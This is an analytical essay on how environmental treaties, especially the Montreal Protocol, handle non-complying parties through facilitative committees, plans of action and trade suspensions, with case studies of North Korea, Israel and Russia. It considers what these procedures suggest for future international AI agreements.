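# Facilitative non-compliance procedures in environmental treaties as models for AI agreements

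## What is a facilitative non-compliance procedure, and why did environmental treaties adopt it?

A non-compliance procedure is a treaty's own process, separate from courts and arbitration, for handling a party that has not met its obligations. A party is a state, or the European Union, that has joined the treaty. Most large environmental treaties have such a procedure, and it is usually facilitative, which means that a standing committee tries to find out why the party fell short and helps it comply, without imposing penalties. Some treaties keep penalties in reserve for parties that don't respond.

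Governments that negotiate an agreement on artificial intelligence will also face parties that file declarations late, lack the staff to carry out the tests they promised, or quietly do what they promised not to do. Environmental treaty committees have handled such failures since 1990, and their record is one place to look for a model.

### What international law offers without such a procedure

Under general international law, a state that breaks a treaty commits a wrongful act against the state it injures. It has to stop, guarantee that it won't repeat the act, and make full reparation. If it refuses, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as withholding a benefit it owes the other state under another treaty.

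Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) provides another remedy for "material breach", which is roughly a repudiation of the treaty or a violation of a provision essential to its purpose. If one party to a two-state treaty commits such a breach, the other may suspend or end the treaty. When a treaty has more parties, the others may do so by unanimous agreement, and a party specially affected by the breach may suspend the treaty between itself and the offender.

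These remedies suit reciprocal obligations. If one country shuts out its neighbour's goods, the neighbour can shut out goods in return, and the first country feels the loss. But if one party breaches a treaty by making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and another responds by restarting its own production, the ozone layer gets thinner and the offender suffers no more than anybody else. Handl (1997), in *Compliance Control Mechanisms and International Environmental Obligations*, concluded that suspending an environmental treaty in response to a breach "would make little sense" and might be counterproductive.

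Another question is who may complain about a breach. Handl pointed out that international courts had taken a narrow view of the "injured state", and that the law still distinguished a state that had suffered material damage from one that was merely a party to the treaty. When harm spreads over the whole atmosphere, any single state may be unable to show an injury of its own. The law has loosened since he wrote. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body that drafts codifications of international law, accepted that any party to a treaty protecting a collective interest may demand that a breach stop. What more such a state may do is still contested.

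Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, noted that all recent environmental treaties had dispute settlement clauses, often elaborate ones, but that no state had ever invoked them despite many instances of non-compliance. Lawsuits are slow and hostile, and if a government missed its target because it lacked money or trained officials, a judgment provides neither.

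Handl saw further reasons why environmental treaties in particular needed a different approach. Their rules are technical, and the parties keep revising them as the science changes, sometimes by informal decisions whose legal force is in doubt. Questions about compliance therefore come up constantly, ranging from trivial to serious. Compliance also costs money, so each party wants to know that its competitors are paying too.

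### The parts of the procedure

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out ozone-depleting substances, had the first such procedure. The negotiators of a 1994 protocol on sulphur emissions modelled theirs on it. The details differ between treaties, but the sequence of steps is fairly similar.

A case opens when one party complains about another, the treaty's secretariat refers suspected non-compliance, or a party reports itself. Handl wanted committees to be able to open cases too, because a secretariat may be unable or unwilling to act on the evidence it holds.

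The case then goes to a standing committee, normally a small one. The Montreal committee has ten members, who represent their governments. Handl reasoned that a small committee is more likely to act than one open to every party, though a larger one reflects more of the interests at stake. The committee gathers facts, mostly by requesting information, and under the Montreal rules it can visit a country only at that country's invitation. The party under review may take part in the discussion but not in drafting the recommendation.

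Finally, the assembly of all the parties decides what to do. Under the Montreal Protocol, it can offer assistance, issue a caution or suspend some of the non-compliant party's rights. Under the Paris Agreement, however, the committee adopts its own decisions and only reports to the assembly, as *The New Generation of Environmental Non-Compliance Procedures and the Question of Legitimacy* (2024) notes. None of these procedures produces formally binding decisions, with the possible exception of one branch of the Kyoto Protocol's committee.

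Handl thought the response to non-compliance should be flexible, but that determining whether a party had failed to comply should not be, because it is close to a judge's work. A committee that bargains over the facts as well as the remedy encourages parties to think that the obligation itself is negotiable. He admitted that even a well-run procedure carries some of this risk, but accepted it because the treaty as a whole stays intact.

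The Montreal negotiators chose a gentle design partly on principle, because they wanted discussion that would build confidence without confrontation. But according to Victor, countries that doubted their own ability to comply also weakened the procedure. The United States, which had proposed an elaborate procedure late in the 1987 talks, became less supportive of a strong one from 1990 because it feared a finding against itself over payments to the treaty's fund. States design these committees knowing that they may one day appear before them, and AI negotiators will probably have the same concern.

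### Does "non-compliance" replace "breach"?

The title of international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi's 1992 article, *Breach of Treaty or Non-Compliance?*, raises the question of whether a party has still broken the law if a committee treats its missed obligation as a problem to solve. The parties may have replaced the legal category of breach with a new one, non-compliance, or they may have kept it and only agreed to discuss it in milder terms.

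Handl reports Koskenniemi's view that a committee case and a legal dispute can run side by side, since discussion in a political body doesn't settle any legal question. If a court or arbitral tribunal is considering the same compliance question, Koskenniemi holds that the legal proceedings take priority and the committee should wait for the ruling. He adds that a party that opened the committee case itself can't switch to dispute settlement while the committee is still dealing with it.

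In the proceedings for the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, China, Saudi Arabia, the European Union and others argued that the process of the Paris Agreement's compliance committee should take precedence over the ordinary rules of state responsibility. Vanuatu and several other states replied that the committee can't replace those rules because it neither adjudicates nor punishes (Samvel and Rao, *In Between the Lines*, Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). The Court rejected the claim of precedence and held that the general rules still apply, because the committee has no power to settle disputes, provide remedies or determine responsibility.

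Samvel and Rao go further, inferring that "breach", "non-compliance" and "failure to comply" refer to the same conduct and differ only in forum and consequences, because the Court used the terms more or less interchangeably. This is plausible but relies heavily on the Court's word choice. In one passage they quote, the Court held that missing an emission commitment "may constitute an internationally wrongful act", and "may" implies that some shortfalls might not be wrongful. Handl likewise thought in 1997 that a state isn't responsible for a failure that is neither intentional nor negligent.

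A facilitative procedure treats a breach more gently but doesn't remove legal responsibility for it. A party can cooperate fully with a compliance committee and still have to answer for the breach in court, where a court has jurisdiction.

### Two theories of why states fall short

Whether a facilitative procedure is enough depends on why states miss their obligations. Two articles from the 1990s set out the positions people still argue from.

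Chayes and Chayes (1993) set out the managerial view in *On Compliance*. They conceded that nobody can measure how well states comply in general. Iraq, for example, invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and it is unclear how to weigh one against the other. They instead adopted the assumption that states tend to comply as a useful starting point, and gave three reasons for it. Governments negotiate treaties to fit their interests, officials follow established rules by routine because recalculating every decision takes time and effort, and states feel some obligation to keep their word.

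If that is right, deliberate violation should be uncommon, and most shortfalls need another explanation. Chayes and Chayes offered three: treaty language is often ambiguous, governments may lack the capacity to do what they promised, and the social and economic changes a treaty calls for take time. They also argued that a treaty needs an acceptable overall level of compliance, not perfect compliance. The remedies are therefore to clarify the rules, supply money and expertise, and make every state's conduct visible. Visibility also deters some violations, because a state that expects to be discovered has less to gain from cheating.

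One of their own examples fits their argument less well. The 1972 treaty on anti-ballistic missiles allowed certain radars only on the periphery of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as four hundred kilometres from the border, and the United States did not react, though it was debatable whether the treaty allowed this. Some observers thought this silence contributed to the Soviet decision to build another radar at Krasnoyarsk, about seven hundred kilometres inside the border. An ambiguous rule can lead to honest mistakes, but it also gives a state a low-risk way to test what it can get away with.

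Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued for the enforcement view in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They agreed that compliance was generally good and that enforcement had played little part in it, but disputed the inference that enforcement is unnecessary. They compared it to the reasoning of a school board member who finds that orchestras make just as few mistakes after a cut in rehearsals and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking that the orchestras switched to easier music. States also choose their treaties, so a high rate of compliance may only show that the treaty requires little.

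They measured a treaty's "depth" by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done anyway, then modelled two states that agree to cut tariffs. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and the treaty holds only if a state that cheats would lose at least as much from the punishment as it gained. In their example, both states start with tariffs of 100 percent, and punishment means going back to high tariffs for some number of periods. A 5 percent cut needs two periods of punishment, and even endless punishment can't support a cut of more than about 37 percent, because future losses count for less. Each period of delay takes 5 percent off the weight of a loss, so endless punishment adds up to only nineteen periods of losses at full weight.

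Downs and colleagues cited the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, which limited warships, as evidence that states do cheat on purpose. Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20 percent over its announced size, and the United States missed most of Japan's violations. Neither ambiguity nor lack of capacity explains such violations. Downs and colleagues also challenged the managerial school's use of the Montreal Protocol, citing economists who found that the protocol mostly codified cuts polluters were already prepared to make.

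That last example was premature. The economists were writing in 1994, and in 1996 Victor described the controls as only then taking full effect. We therefore can't tell from the Protocol's early years whether help is enough once a treaty becomes demanding.

The general argument is stronger, but Downs and colleagues said that it applies only where each party would gain by cheating while the others comply. If such situations are rarer than game theorists suppose, they wrote, the argument "fizzles". They also acknowledged that some deep arms control agreements of the late Cold War and after seemed to need little enforcement, though they suspected that the political change in Moscow explained much of this. For AI, a good deal depends on what a state could gain by breaking the particular promise it made.

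### Three kinds of AI obligation

AI agreements could contain different kinds of promises. A reporting duty requires a party to declare, for example, every computing site above a certain size. A process duty requires steps such as testing powerful models before their release. A hard limit forbids, for example, training a model with more than a set amount of computation.

A late declaration of computing sites looks like the kind of shortfall Chayes and Chayes had in mind, while a secret training run above a limit looks much more like the *Atago*. But you can't tell from the type of violation whether the state was dishonest. A state can leave a site off its declaration on purpose, and it can exceed a limit because a company on its territory did so without telling anyone.

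There is still little treaty law on AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a Framework Convention on artificial intelligence for signature in September 2024. States that ratify it must adopt measures to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must report periodically on what they have done. These duties mainly concern process, and the convention does not limit the computation used in training. The European Union's AI Act is also binding and is more detailed, but regulators and courts enforce it inside a single legal order, so it is closer to domestic law than to treaties that rely on a compliance committee.

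## How does the Montreal Protocol handle a country that falls short?

The Montreal Protocol limits how much of each ozone-depleting chemical a country may produce and consume in a year, and it lowers these limits in steps, to zero or close to it for most chemicals. Consumption means production plus imports minus exports, so a government can calculate it from factory and customs records. Developing countries follow a later timetable. An amendment agreed in Kigali in 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), refrigerants that do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

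Under Article 7, every party reports its figures once a year to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Nairobi, which compares them with the party's limits. By July 2026, 197 of the 198 parties had reported for 2024, according to the secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026). An apparent excess is sometimes a mistake, and six countries that the secretariat had listed as possibly over their 2024 limits, including Sri Lanka and Uganda, later sent corrected data.

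Parties must also license imports and exports of the controlled chemicals. A government that issues licences knows who is shipping what, and it can refuse a shipment that would take the country over its limit. The secretariat passes exporting countries' trade reports on to the countries they name as destinations, which allows a partial cross-check. Exporting countries named a destination for 99 percent of the exports they reported for 2024, but importing countries named a source for only 72 percent of their imports.

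### How a case opens

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) sets out the rules for handling a case in only sixteen paragraphs. They explain how each of the three triggers opens a case.

A party that doubts another party is meeting its obligations can write to the secretariat and enclose supporting evidence. The secretariat has two weeks to forward the complaint to the accused party, which then has three months to reply, or longer if the circumstances call for it. If no reply comes, the secretariat sends a reminder. It must pass the file to the Implementation Committee within six months of receiving the complaint, even if the accused party has not replied.

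The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex IV*, the version the parties adopted in 1992, includes neither the reminder nor the six-month limit. The secretariat forwarded the complaint together with the accused party's reply, and had no deadline for doing so. A government that never answered could presumably have stalled the case.

The secretariat can also act on its own if it notices a possible failure while preparing its report to the parties. It asks the country for information. If the country doesn't answer within three months, or if administrative and diplomatic contacts don't settle the matter, the secretariat informs the committee. This deadline can also be extended, and no six-month limit applies.

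Finally, a party can report itself if it concludes that it can't fully comply despite its "best, bona fide efforts". It has to explain what it thinks caused the problem, and the secretariat sends the explanation to the committee.

By the end of 1995 no government had formally accused another. Victor found that the only formal submissions came from five formerly communist countries, including Russia, that reported themselves. They had a financial reason to do so. They didn't count as developing countries and so couldn't draw on the Protocol's own fund, and the Global Environment Facility, a separate international fund, wanted the committee to approve the plans of three of them before it paid for further projects. By contrast, a government that accuses another loses goodwill and may be the next to miss a target.

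### From the committee to the Meeting of the Parties

The committee has to identify "the facts and possible causes" of a shortfall "as best it can", a duty the parties added in 1998. It can request more information through the secretariat and, if the country invites it, gather information there. It also has to exchange information with the body that runs the Protocol's fund for developing countries. That exchange helps when the cause is a lack of money.

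The procedure aims for an "amicable solution" that respects the treaty. In the early cases, the committee kept telling countries that it had neither the wish nor the authority to adjust the Protocol's obligations to their circumstances. Belarus, Russia and Ukraine wanted such an adjustment. Victor thought this might explain why they at first only informed the committee that they would fail to comply, and did not ask for its advice.

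Committee members must protect anything they learn in confidence, since production figures can be valuable to competitors. Anyone can read the committee's reports, but its meetings are less open. In 1995 it refused an environmental group's request to attend, saying an outsider could inhibit frank discussion.

The committee's recommendation then goes to the Meeting of the Parties, the assembly of all the parties, which rarely departs from it. In November 2025, for example, the parties adopted all nine of the committee's draft decisions (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025, *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*).

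Some cases stay with the committee for a while before the assembly has anything to decide. In 2025 Israel reported itself for exceeding its 2024 limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), refrigerants and foam-making chemicals that the Protocol is phasing out. The committee's recommendation, published by the Ozone Secretariat, gives Israel's consumption as 4.33 ODP-tonnes "above the limit" of 1.6. An ODP-tonne is a tonne weighted by how strongly the substance depletes ozone. It is unclear from the wording whether 4.33 was Israel's total consumption or the excess.

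Israel explained the excess and said it was working on a plan of action but couldn't finish it before the committee's second meeting of the year. A plan of action is a set of dated commitments for returning to compliance. The committee noted the explanation, asked for the plan by 31 March 2026 and invited Israel to send a representative to its next meeting. It issued no caution and sent no draft decision to the Meeting of the Parties. By July 2026 Israel had submitted a revised plan, which was on the agenda for the committee's meeting that month.

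By then, more than eighteen months had passed since the end of the year in which Israel exceeded its limit. A delay that long does little harm when the excess is a few tonnes of refrigerant. Israel also revealed little by reporting itself, because its annual data would have shown the excess anyway.

### What the parties can do in response

In 1992 the parties adopted an "indicative list" of measures that the Meeting of the Parties might take. It has three items:

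- Item A is assistance. This can mean help with collecting and reporting data, technical advice, training, the transfer of technology, or money.
- Item B is a caution, which is a formal warning. In November 2025 the parties warned Tajikistan, Zambia, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that they would consider further measures if the three didn't return to compliance with their HFC limits.
- Item C is the suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, such as the right to trade in controlled substances or to receive money from the fund. Any suspension has to follow the general international rules on suspending treaties.

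The parties can choose among these measures and often combine them. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, for example, submitted a plan that would have brought it back into compliance only in 2035. The parties asked for a revised plan, urged the country to work on it with the agencies that carry out the fund's projects, and added a caution. A country can also receive a caution without being a proven offender. Zambia had corrected its data by July 2026, so its case may have started with a reporting error.

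The list disappointed those who wanted a stronger procedure. The parties had asked a group of legal experts for tougher options, but the group couldn't agree on whether the committee should make strict judgments backed by such measures. Victor wrote in 1996 that the list hadn't changed the parties' behaviour and wouldn't in the future. Item C then went unused until November 2025, when the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with North Korea, which had repeatedly exceeded its limits. The suspension shows that the parties are willing to go beyond warnings, though it doesn't refute Victor's forecast, which was about behaviour.

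### Money and trade

The committee can only discuss a case, publicise it and make a recommendation, but two other parts of the Protocol give governments a material reason to cooperate.

The Multilateral Fund, which the parties set up in 1990, pays developing countries' "incremental costs", meaning the extra costs the treaty imposes, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a different coolant. Richer countries refill the Fund every three years. In 2023 the parties agreed on almost $1 billion, the largest amount so far. For 2027 to 2029, the Protocol's technical panel estimates that the Fund will need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). Several donors doubt that estimate, and New Zealand and the United States complained that overestimates leave large sums unspent.

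The Fund's staff and the four international agencies that carry out its projects attend the committee's meetings, so members can ask them whether a delayed project explains why a country is over its limit.

The other is Article 4, which restricts trade in controlled substances with states that haven't joined. These states could avoid the restrictions by submitting data showing that they kept to the limits anyway. By the end of 1995 the committee had examined data from 22 such states and accepted 13. A country that imported its refrigerants lost access to most suppliers if it stayed out of the Protocol and ignored its limits.

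Article 4 is needed much less now that every country has joined, and the secretariat detected no trade with non-parties in 2024 or 2025. But the article has become relevant to parties that break the rules. When the committee warned North Korea in 2025, it referred to "actions available under Article 4", such as ensuring that exporting countries stopped supplying the chemicals in question. A party suspended in this way is treated, for those chemicals, much like a state that never joined.

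Victor tried to work out which of these pressures had moved governments between 1990 and 1995. The committee's questioning had some effect when compliance was easy. In 1993 the committee invited nine countries that had persistently failed to report their baseline data, which are used to calculate each country's limits. Six came, and five countries either brought the data or sent it shortly before the meeting.

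Victor judged, however, that the Fund influenced developing countries much more than the committee did, because it paid for gathering the data and training officials to report it. The threat to withdraw that money was also effective. In 1994 the parties decided to cut off funding to countries that still hadn't supplied baseline data a year after their national programme was approved and the Fund's support for their institutions was in place. When Mauritania failed to report, the committee recommended withdrawing the status that entitled it to funding, and Mauritania sent the data within days.

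Victor mainly credited the trade restrictions and the Fund for the large number of developing countries that had joined the Protocol. He concluded that the committee's "soft" approach worked better because it had a "hard" edge.

The evidence that the threat works is thin, though. Mauritania is a single case, and it only had to hand over some statistics. Shutting down a profitable industry would be a much harder test, and the study ended before developing countries faced strict limits on the chemicals. The threat also covered only baseline data, and in 1995 about half of the parties had still not sent their annual figures for 1993.

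Withholding money only affects countries that receive it, and the committee put no comparable pressure on donors. According to Victor, contributions to the Fund were the only significant commitment that never appeared on the committee's agenda. Most donors regarded the payments as binding, but the United States regarded them as voluntary, and nobody wanted to endanger the arrangement by trying to settle the question. About 22 percent of the agreed contributions were unpaid at the time, and Belarus, Russia and Ukraine owed half of that amount. Victor also warned against pressing recipients too hard, because countries that lost their funding might go back to making and using the chemicals outside the treaty.

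Like the Montreal Protocol's donors, the states with the most advanced AI industries wouldn't need a fund's money, so threatening to withhold it would not pressure them to comply.

### Who sits on the committee

The Meeting of the Parties elects ten parties to the committee for two-year terms, normally five each year, aiming for geographical balance. A party can serve two terms in a row and must then take a year off. In 2026 each of the five UN regional groups holds two seats: Benin and Kenya for Africa, Lebanon and Saudi Arabia for Asia and the Pacific, Azerbaijan and Montenegro for Eastern Europe, the Dominican Republic and Ecuador for Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Netherlands and Norway for Western Europe and others. Lebanon, which now helps to judge cases of missing data, didn't appear when the committee invited it to explain its own missing data in 1994.

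Victor contrasted these government representatives with the members of the International Labour Organization's supervisory committees, most of whom serve as individual experts. The Montreal Protocol has only one such committee, which handles both technical and political questions, and governments wanted to keep control of the political ones. The committee has called on the Protocol's expert panel for technical advice.

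Elections are usually a formality because each regional group agrees on its candidate beforehand. In November 2025 the Eastern European group failed to agree. Its members were arguing over whether five Central Asian states belonged to the group. Kyrgyzstan complained that some countries wanted to exclude the five after more than thirty years and stop them from nominating candidates.

There was no agreed candidate, so Czechia nominated itself. Russia objected that the parties could elect only candidates whom a regional group had formally nominated. Sollberger and colleagues noted, however, that Kazakhstan had recently nominated itself for a seat on the Multilateral Fund's governing committee and nobody had opposed it. Twenty-four countries spoke in support of Czechia, while Kyrgyzstan supported Russia. The meeting ran past midnight on its last day, and the parties decided to hold an extraordinary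 meeting the following July. All five seats up for election stayed unfilled, although four of the candidates were uncontested.

By July 2026 the Eastern European group had two nominees. The head of the Ozone Secretariat told the parties that they might have to vote, which would be the first time in the Protocol's forty years that they had failed to reach consensus. But Uzbekistan withdrew, the group agreed on Azerbaijan, and on 14 July the parties elected all five members by acclamation. The meeting took fifty minutes, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Sixth Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2026). The wider dispute about the regional group was still on the agenda of another meeting that week.

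The practical damage was small. The committee met on 18 and 19 July, somewhat later than usual, and the secretariat even found the delay useful because its staff had been able to talk in person with countries whose cases were coming up. But for the first half of 2026 only five of the ten seats had confirmed members, so an urgent case that spring would have gone to a committee with only half its members. The procedure has no rule for filling a vacancy when the parties can't agree.

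The dispute had nothing to do with ozone or any country's compliance. When a committee's members are states, their other quarrels can delay its work, and a habit of deciding by consensus lets one or two governments keep seats empty for months. The parties could have voted, but a large majority preferred to wait eight months. If the parties to an AI agreement had the same habit, a government that expected an inquiry into its conduct could delay it by blocking an election to the committee.

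## What does a plan of action with yearly targets achieve, and what happens when it is missed?

A country that exceeds a limit often can't get back under it within a year, because the equipment that needs the chemical is still running. The Montreal committee then asks for a plan of action. The government drafts the plan, often with help from a UN agency. The committee reviews it, and the Meeting of the Parties records the commitments in a decision. The committee can then compare each year's data with a target the government agreed to in advance.

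### How a plan is built

The process starts with the cause of the shortfall, because the remedy depends on it. Zambia turned out not to need a plan, because its officials had counted some refrigerant mixtures twice, once as mixtures and once as their ingredients. After they checked the data against the revenue authority's import records, Zambia's corrected consumption figure was within the limit, and the committee closed the case in July 2026.

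In 2024, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed HFCs equivalent to 45,975 tonnes of carbon dioxide, against a limit of 25,280. The government blamed the excess on the aftermath of a 2021 volcanic eruption, when rebuilding and new investment brought in a lot of cooling equipment.

A plan's core is its benchmarks, measurable targets that are usually set for each year. Saint Vincent first proposed to return to compliance in 2034, because much of its equipment would last until about then. Many committee members thought this was too slow, and one suggested 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat's report of the committee's autumn 2025 meeting. The government sent a revised plan in June 2026 with a target of 2027.

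A faster schedule can cause shortages, though. Saint Vincent met its 2025 limit by sharply restricting imports, but then struggled to supply enough refrigerant for repairs. It raised the import quota again for 2026 and doesn't expect to be reliably within its limit until 2027. One year within the limit therefore doesn't always mean that the problem is over.

A plan's benchmark can temporarily exceed the treaty's limit. North Korea's 2020 plan let it consume 58 ODP-tonnes of HCFCs a year in 2021 and 2022, although the Protocol allowed only 50.7. The committee had told countries in the 1990s that it couldn't relax their obligations, and the lower limit still formally applied to North Korea, but in practice a country that keeps to its plan gets extra time to comply.

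A country that follows its plan also keeps its access to aid. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXII/6* (2020), which contains North Korea's plan, the parties agreed to treat the country like "a party in good standing" as long as it was working towards and meeting specific control measures. It stayed eligible for assistance, subject to UN sanctions.

Plans also include national policies, such as import bans, quotas or compulsory training for refrigeration technicians. Governments use these policies to bring consumption down, since private importers and repair shops do most of the buying. The committee can also check the policies before the annual data arrive, which can be nine months after the year ends.

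The last element is a standing warning. In the decision that accepted North Korea's plan, the parties said they would consider suspending some of the country's treaty rights if it failed to return to compliance.

All this depends on the government writing a plan. Tajikistan had until 31 March 2026 to submit one for its excess HFC consumption. By July it had sent nothing, and the committee asked it to submit the plan by 15 September.

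### North Korea misses its benchmarks

North Korea joined the Protocol in 1995 and counts as a developing country, so it can draw on the Multilateral Fund. By 2020 the Fund had approved $23,569,025 to help it comply. But a North Korean representative told the committee in July 2025 that deliveries of production facilities for substitute chemicals had stopped in 2014. He added that his government had warned the secretariat in April 2019 that the country could no longer meet its HCFC target.

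The table shows North Korea's reported HCFC figures and its targets, in ODP-tonnes. The figures come from the 2020 decision and the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/12* (2025). For 2020 and 2022, the committee's reports say only that North Korea kept to its plan.

| Year | Most it could consume | Reported consumption | Most it could produce | Reported production |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 (treaty limit) | 70.2 | 72.27 | 24.8 | 26.95 |
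| 2020 (plan) | 72.27 | within plan | 26.95 | within plan |
| 2021 (plan) | 58.00 | 58.03 | 24.80 | 24.81 |
| 2022 (plan) | 58.00 | within plan | 24.80 | within plan |
| 2023 (plan) | 33.20 | 57.76 | 0 | 24.77 |
| 2024 (treaty limit) | 50.7 | 51.43 | 17.9 | 21.61 |

North Korea's 2021 excess was trivial, and the parties wrote only that it "did not strictly adhere" to its commitments. The case became serious because North Korea didn't explain the excess. The committee had asked for an explanation three times before the parties issued a second caution in 2023, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/18*. By then North Korea had also failed to report its 2022 data.

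In March 2024, two North Korean representatives met the secretariat and finally gave an explanation, though not in writing. They attributed the 2021 excess to a calculation error. The government only had to send a request with an explanatory note to correct the figure, but it never did. That November, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/16* (2024), the parties again complained that they had no explanation and issued a third caution.

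The 2023 figures were much worse. North Korea had promised to stop producing HCFCs that year, but it reported almost exactly the same production as in 2021. The benchmarks for 2023 were stricter than the treaty required, but North Korea also exceeded the treaty's limits, by about 14 percent for consumption and 38 percent for production.

The plan may never have been realistic. When North Korea submitted it in October 2020, it said that carrying it out would depend on technical and financial help. UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency, had asked the Security Council to exempt the necessary equipment from sanctions, and the Council had refused, according to Hankyung's *북한, 오존층 파괴물질 감축계획 미이행…"대북제재 때문"*, a 2021 South Korean news report. UNIDO told North Korea that the work could go ahead only if the Council lifted the sanctions or granted an exemption.

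The committee heard about this refusal in mid-November 2020. Less than two weeks later the parties accepted the plan anyway, including the promise of zero production by 2023. They set fixed dates for the cuts while another UN body was blocking the equipment North Korea needed to carry out those cuts.

North Korea blamed its failure entirely on those it said had politicised the aid. That explains why the factory equipment was missing, but not why North Korea didn't send the letters. A progress report on national policies would have required few resources. The UN Environment Programme could have provided information and advice despite the sanctions, but North Korea didn't ask for either.

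In July 2025 the committee gave North Korea a final deadline of 15 September and said it would recommend stronger measures if the country missed it. According to the Ozone Secretariat's report of that meeting, some members sympathised with the country's difficulties, and one pointed out that its production and consumption had fallen. North Korea did not reply by the deadline.

In November 2025 the parties suspended all trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties. The suspension lasts until North Korea's data show a return to compliance and the committee recommends lifting it, or until the Meeting of the Parties decides otherwise. It came nearly six years after the end of 2019, the first year in which North Korea exceeded its limits.

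The size of the excess doesn't explain why the parties went so far. Israel's total HCFC consumption in 2024 was 4.33 ODP-tonnes, 2.7 times its limit, while North Korea exceeded its limit by 1.4 percent that year. North Korea had a longer record of excesses and was also producing too much. But Israel had reported its own excess and explained that an emergency order of November 2023 had lifted import limits for critical defence and medical uses. Its consumption had fallen to 0.47 ODP-tonnes by 2025. The committee reviewed Israel's plan in July 2026 and sent the Meeting of the Parties a draft decision on the case.

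A committee that relies on cooperation has good reason to treat a failure to reply as more serious than a missed target, because it can't find a remedy without knowing why the target was missed. The risk is that a government with no intention of complying could gain several years by answering every letter.

### What the suspension changed

In a December 2025 note, North Korea called the suspension "wholly unacceptable" but said it would continue to carry out its obligations. By July 2026 it hadn't reported its 2025 data.

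There may have been little trade for the suspension to stop. The Ozone Secretariat told the committee in July 2026 that no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021, though a few had reported small imports from it in 2025, according to the secretariat's report of the meeting.

This is hard to reconcile with North Korea's own figures. It reported consuming 51.43 ODP-tonnes in 2024 and producing only 21.61, which would mean it imported about 30 more than it exported. HCFCs deplete ozone only weakly for their weight, so 30 ODP-tonnes would be several hundred tonnes of the chemicals. Either somebody supplied them without reporting it, or North Korea's figures are wrong. If the trade was already unreported, banning legal trade wouldn't affect it.

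North Korea reported every number in the table itself. The committee can gather information inside a country if invited, but as far as the secretariat knew in 2026, it had never done so. The apparent fall in North Korea's consumption, of nearly 30 percent between 2019 and 2024, is therefore encouraging but unconfirmed. If the government had simply reported that it met its benchmarks, the committee might have had nothing to act on.

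After the suspension, the committee went back to offering help. Secretariat staff had tried repeatedly to reach North Korea's government, and in July 2026 they held several meetings with a member of its mission to Thailand. They proposed a regular channel of communication and possibly a new plan of action that would take the sanctions into account. The committee gave North Korea 60 days to respond properly, after which the secretariat was to look for other ways to reach it, including through a third country. Six years after the parties accepted a plan that depended on aid, the committee was still finding out what aid was possible. It asked the secretariat to summarise what the sanctions forbid and to explore whether an online workshop was feasible.

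Meanwhile, compliance has become harder. In 2025 the limit for developing countries fell to 32.5 percent of their baseline, which for North Korea is about 25 ODP-tonnes. The consumption it reported for 2024 was slightly over that year's limit, but the same amount in 2025 would have been about double the new limit.

The parties met again in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026. Press coverage focused on the Multilateral Fund, and it is unclear from that coverage whether the parties made any new decision on North Korea. The suspension doesn't need renewing, so it continues unless they changed it.

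They did agree on less money for developing countries. The Fund will have $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which only $360 million is new and the rest is left over from earlier years, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The previous three-year total was $965 million, as KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) noted, and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a non-governmental organisation, had estimated a need of at least $1.23 billion. The large carry-over partly supports the donors who complained that the Fund wasn't spending what it had. But if the agency's estimate is closer to the real need, more countries may get too little help to meet their benchmarks.

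### Russia in 1995 and the "first" suspension

Russia's case began in 1995, before it had broken the limits on production and consumption. It told the committee that it wouldn't be able to stop making and using CFCs, the most damaging of the common ozone-depleting chemicals, by the start of 1996, the deadline for industrialised countries. Of the five formerly communist countries that reported themselves that year, Victor considered Russia, Belarus and Ukraine the hardest cases because they could comply only through costly projects.

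The Global Environment Facility would pay only for plans that the committee had approved. The committee would therefore have to review each country's progress regularly, and Russia's plan was a condition of funding as well as a promise to the other parties.

At their December 1995 meeting in Vienna, the parties also limited Russia's exports of the controlled chemicals, mainly to other former Soviet states, despite Russia's objections. Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000, about five years late, after the Facility and several donor governments had helped pay for the change.

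The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Highlights and images for 4 November 2025* (2025) called the proposed suspension of North Korea's trade a first under the Protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's *MOP37* likewise describes the 2025 meeting as the first to suspend a party's trade rights in this way. Both descriptions seem to conflict with the parties' restriction of Russia's exports in 1995.

The difference seems to be one of legal form. In its July 2026 report, the secretariat described the North Korean case more precisely as the first time the parties had applied item C of the indicative list, which lets them suspend a party's rights and privileges. The limits on Russia's exports were among the conditions for handling its phase-out, and the parties didn't present them as a suspension under item C. They were also narrower, since Russia could still sell to some of its neighbours, whereas North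 Korea can no longer buy or sell HCFCs anywhere within the treaty.

The formal severity of a sanction is a poor guide to how much pressure it creates. The milder measure, against Russia, may well have had the greater effect, because Russia had factories and foreign customers and would lose money if it lost part of its export market. North Korea had hardly any HCFC trade left to lose, according to the other parties' records.

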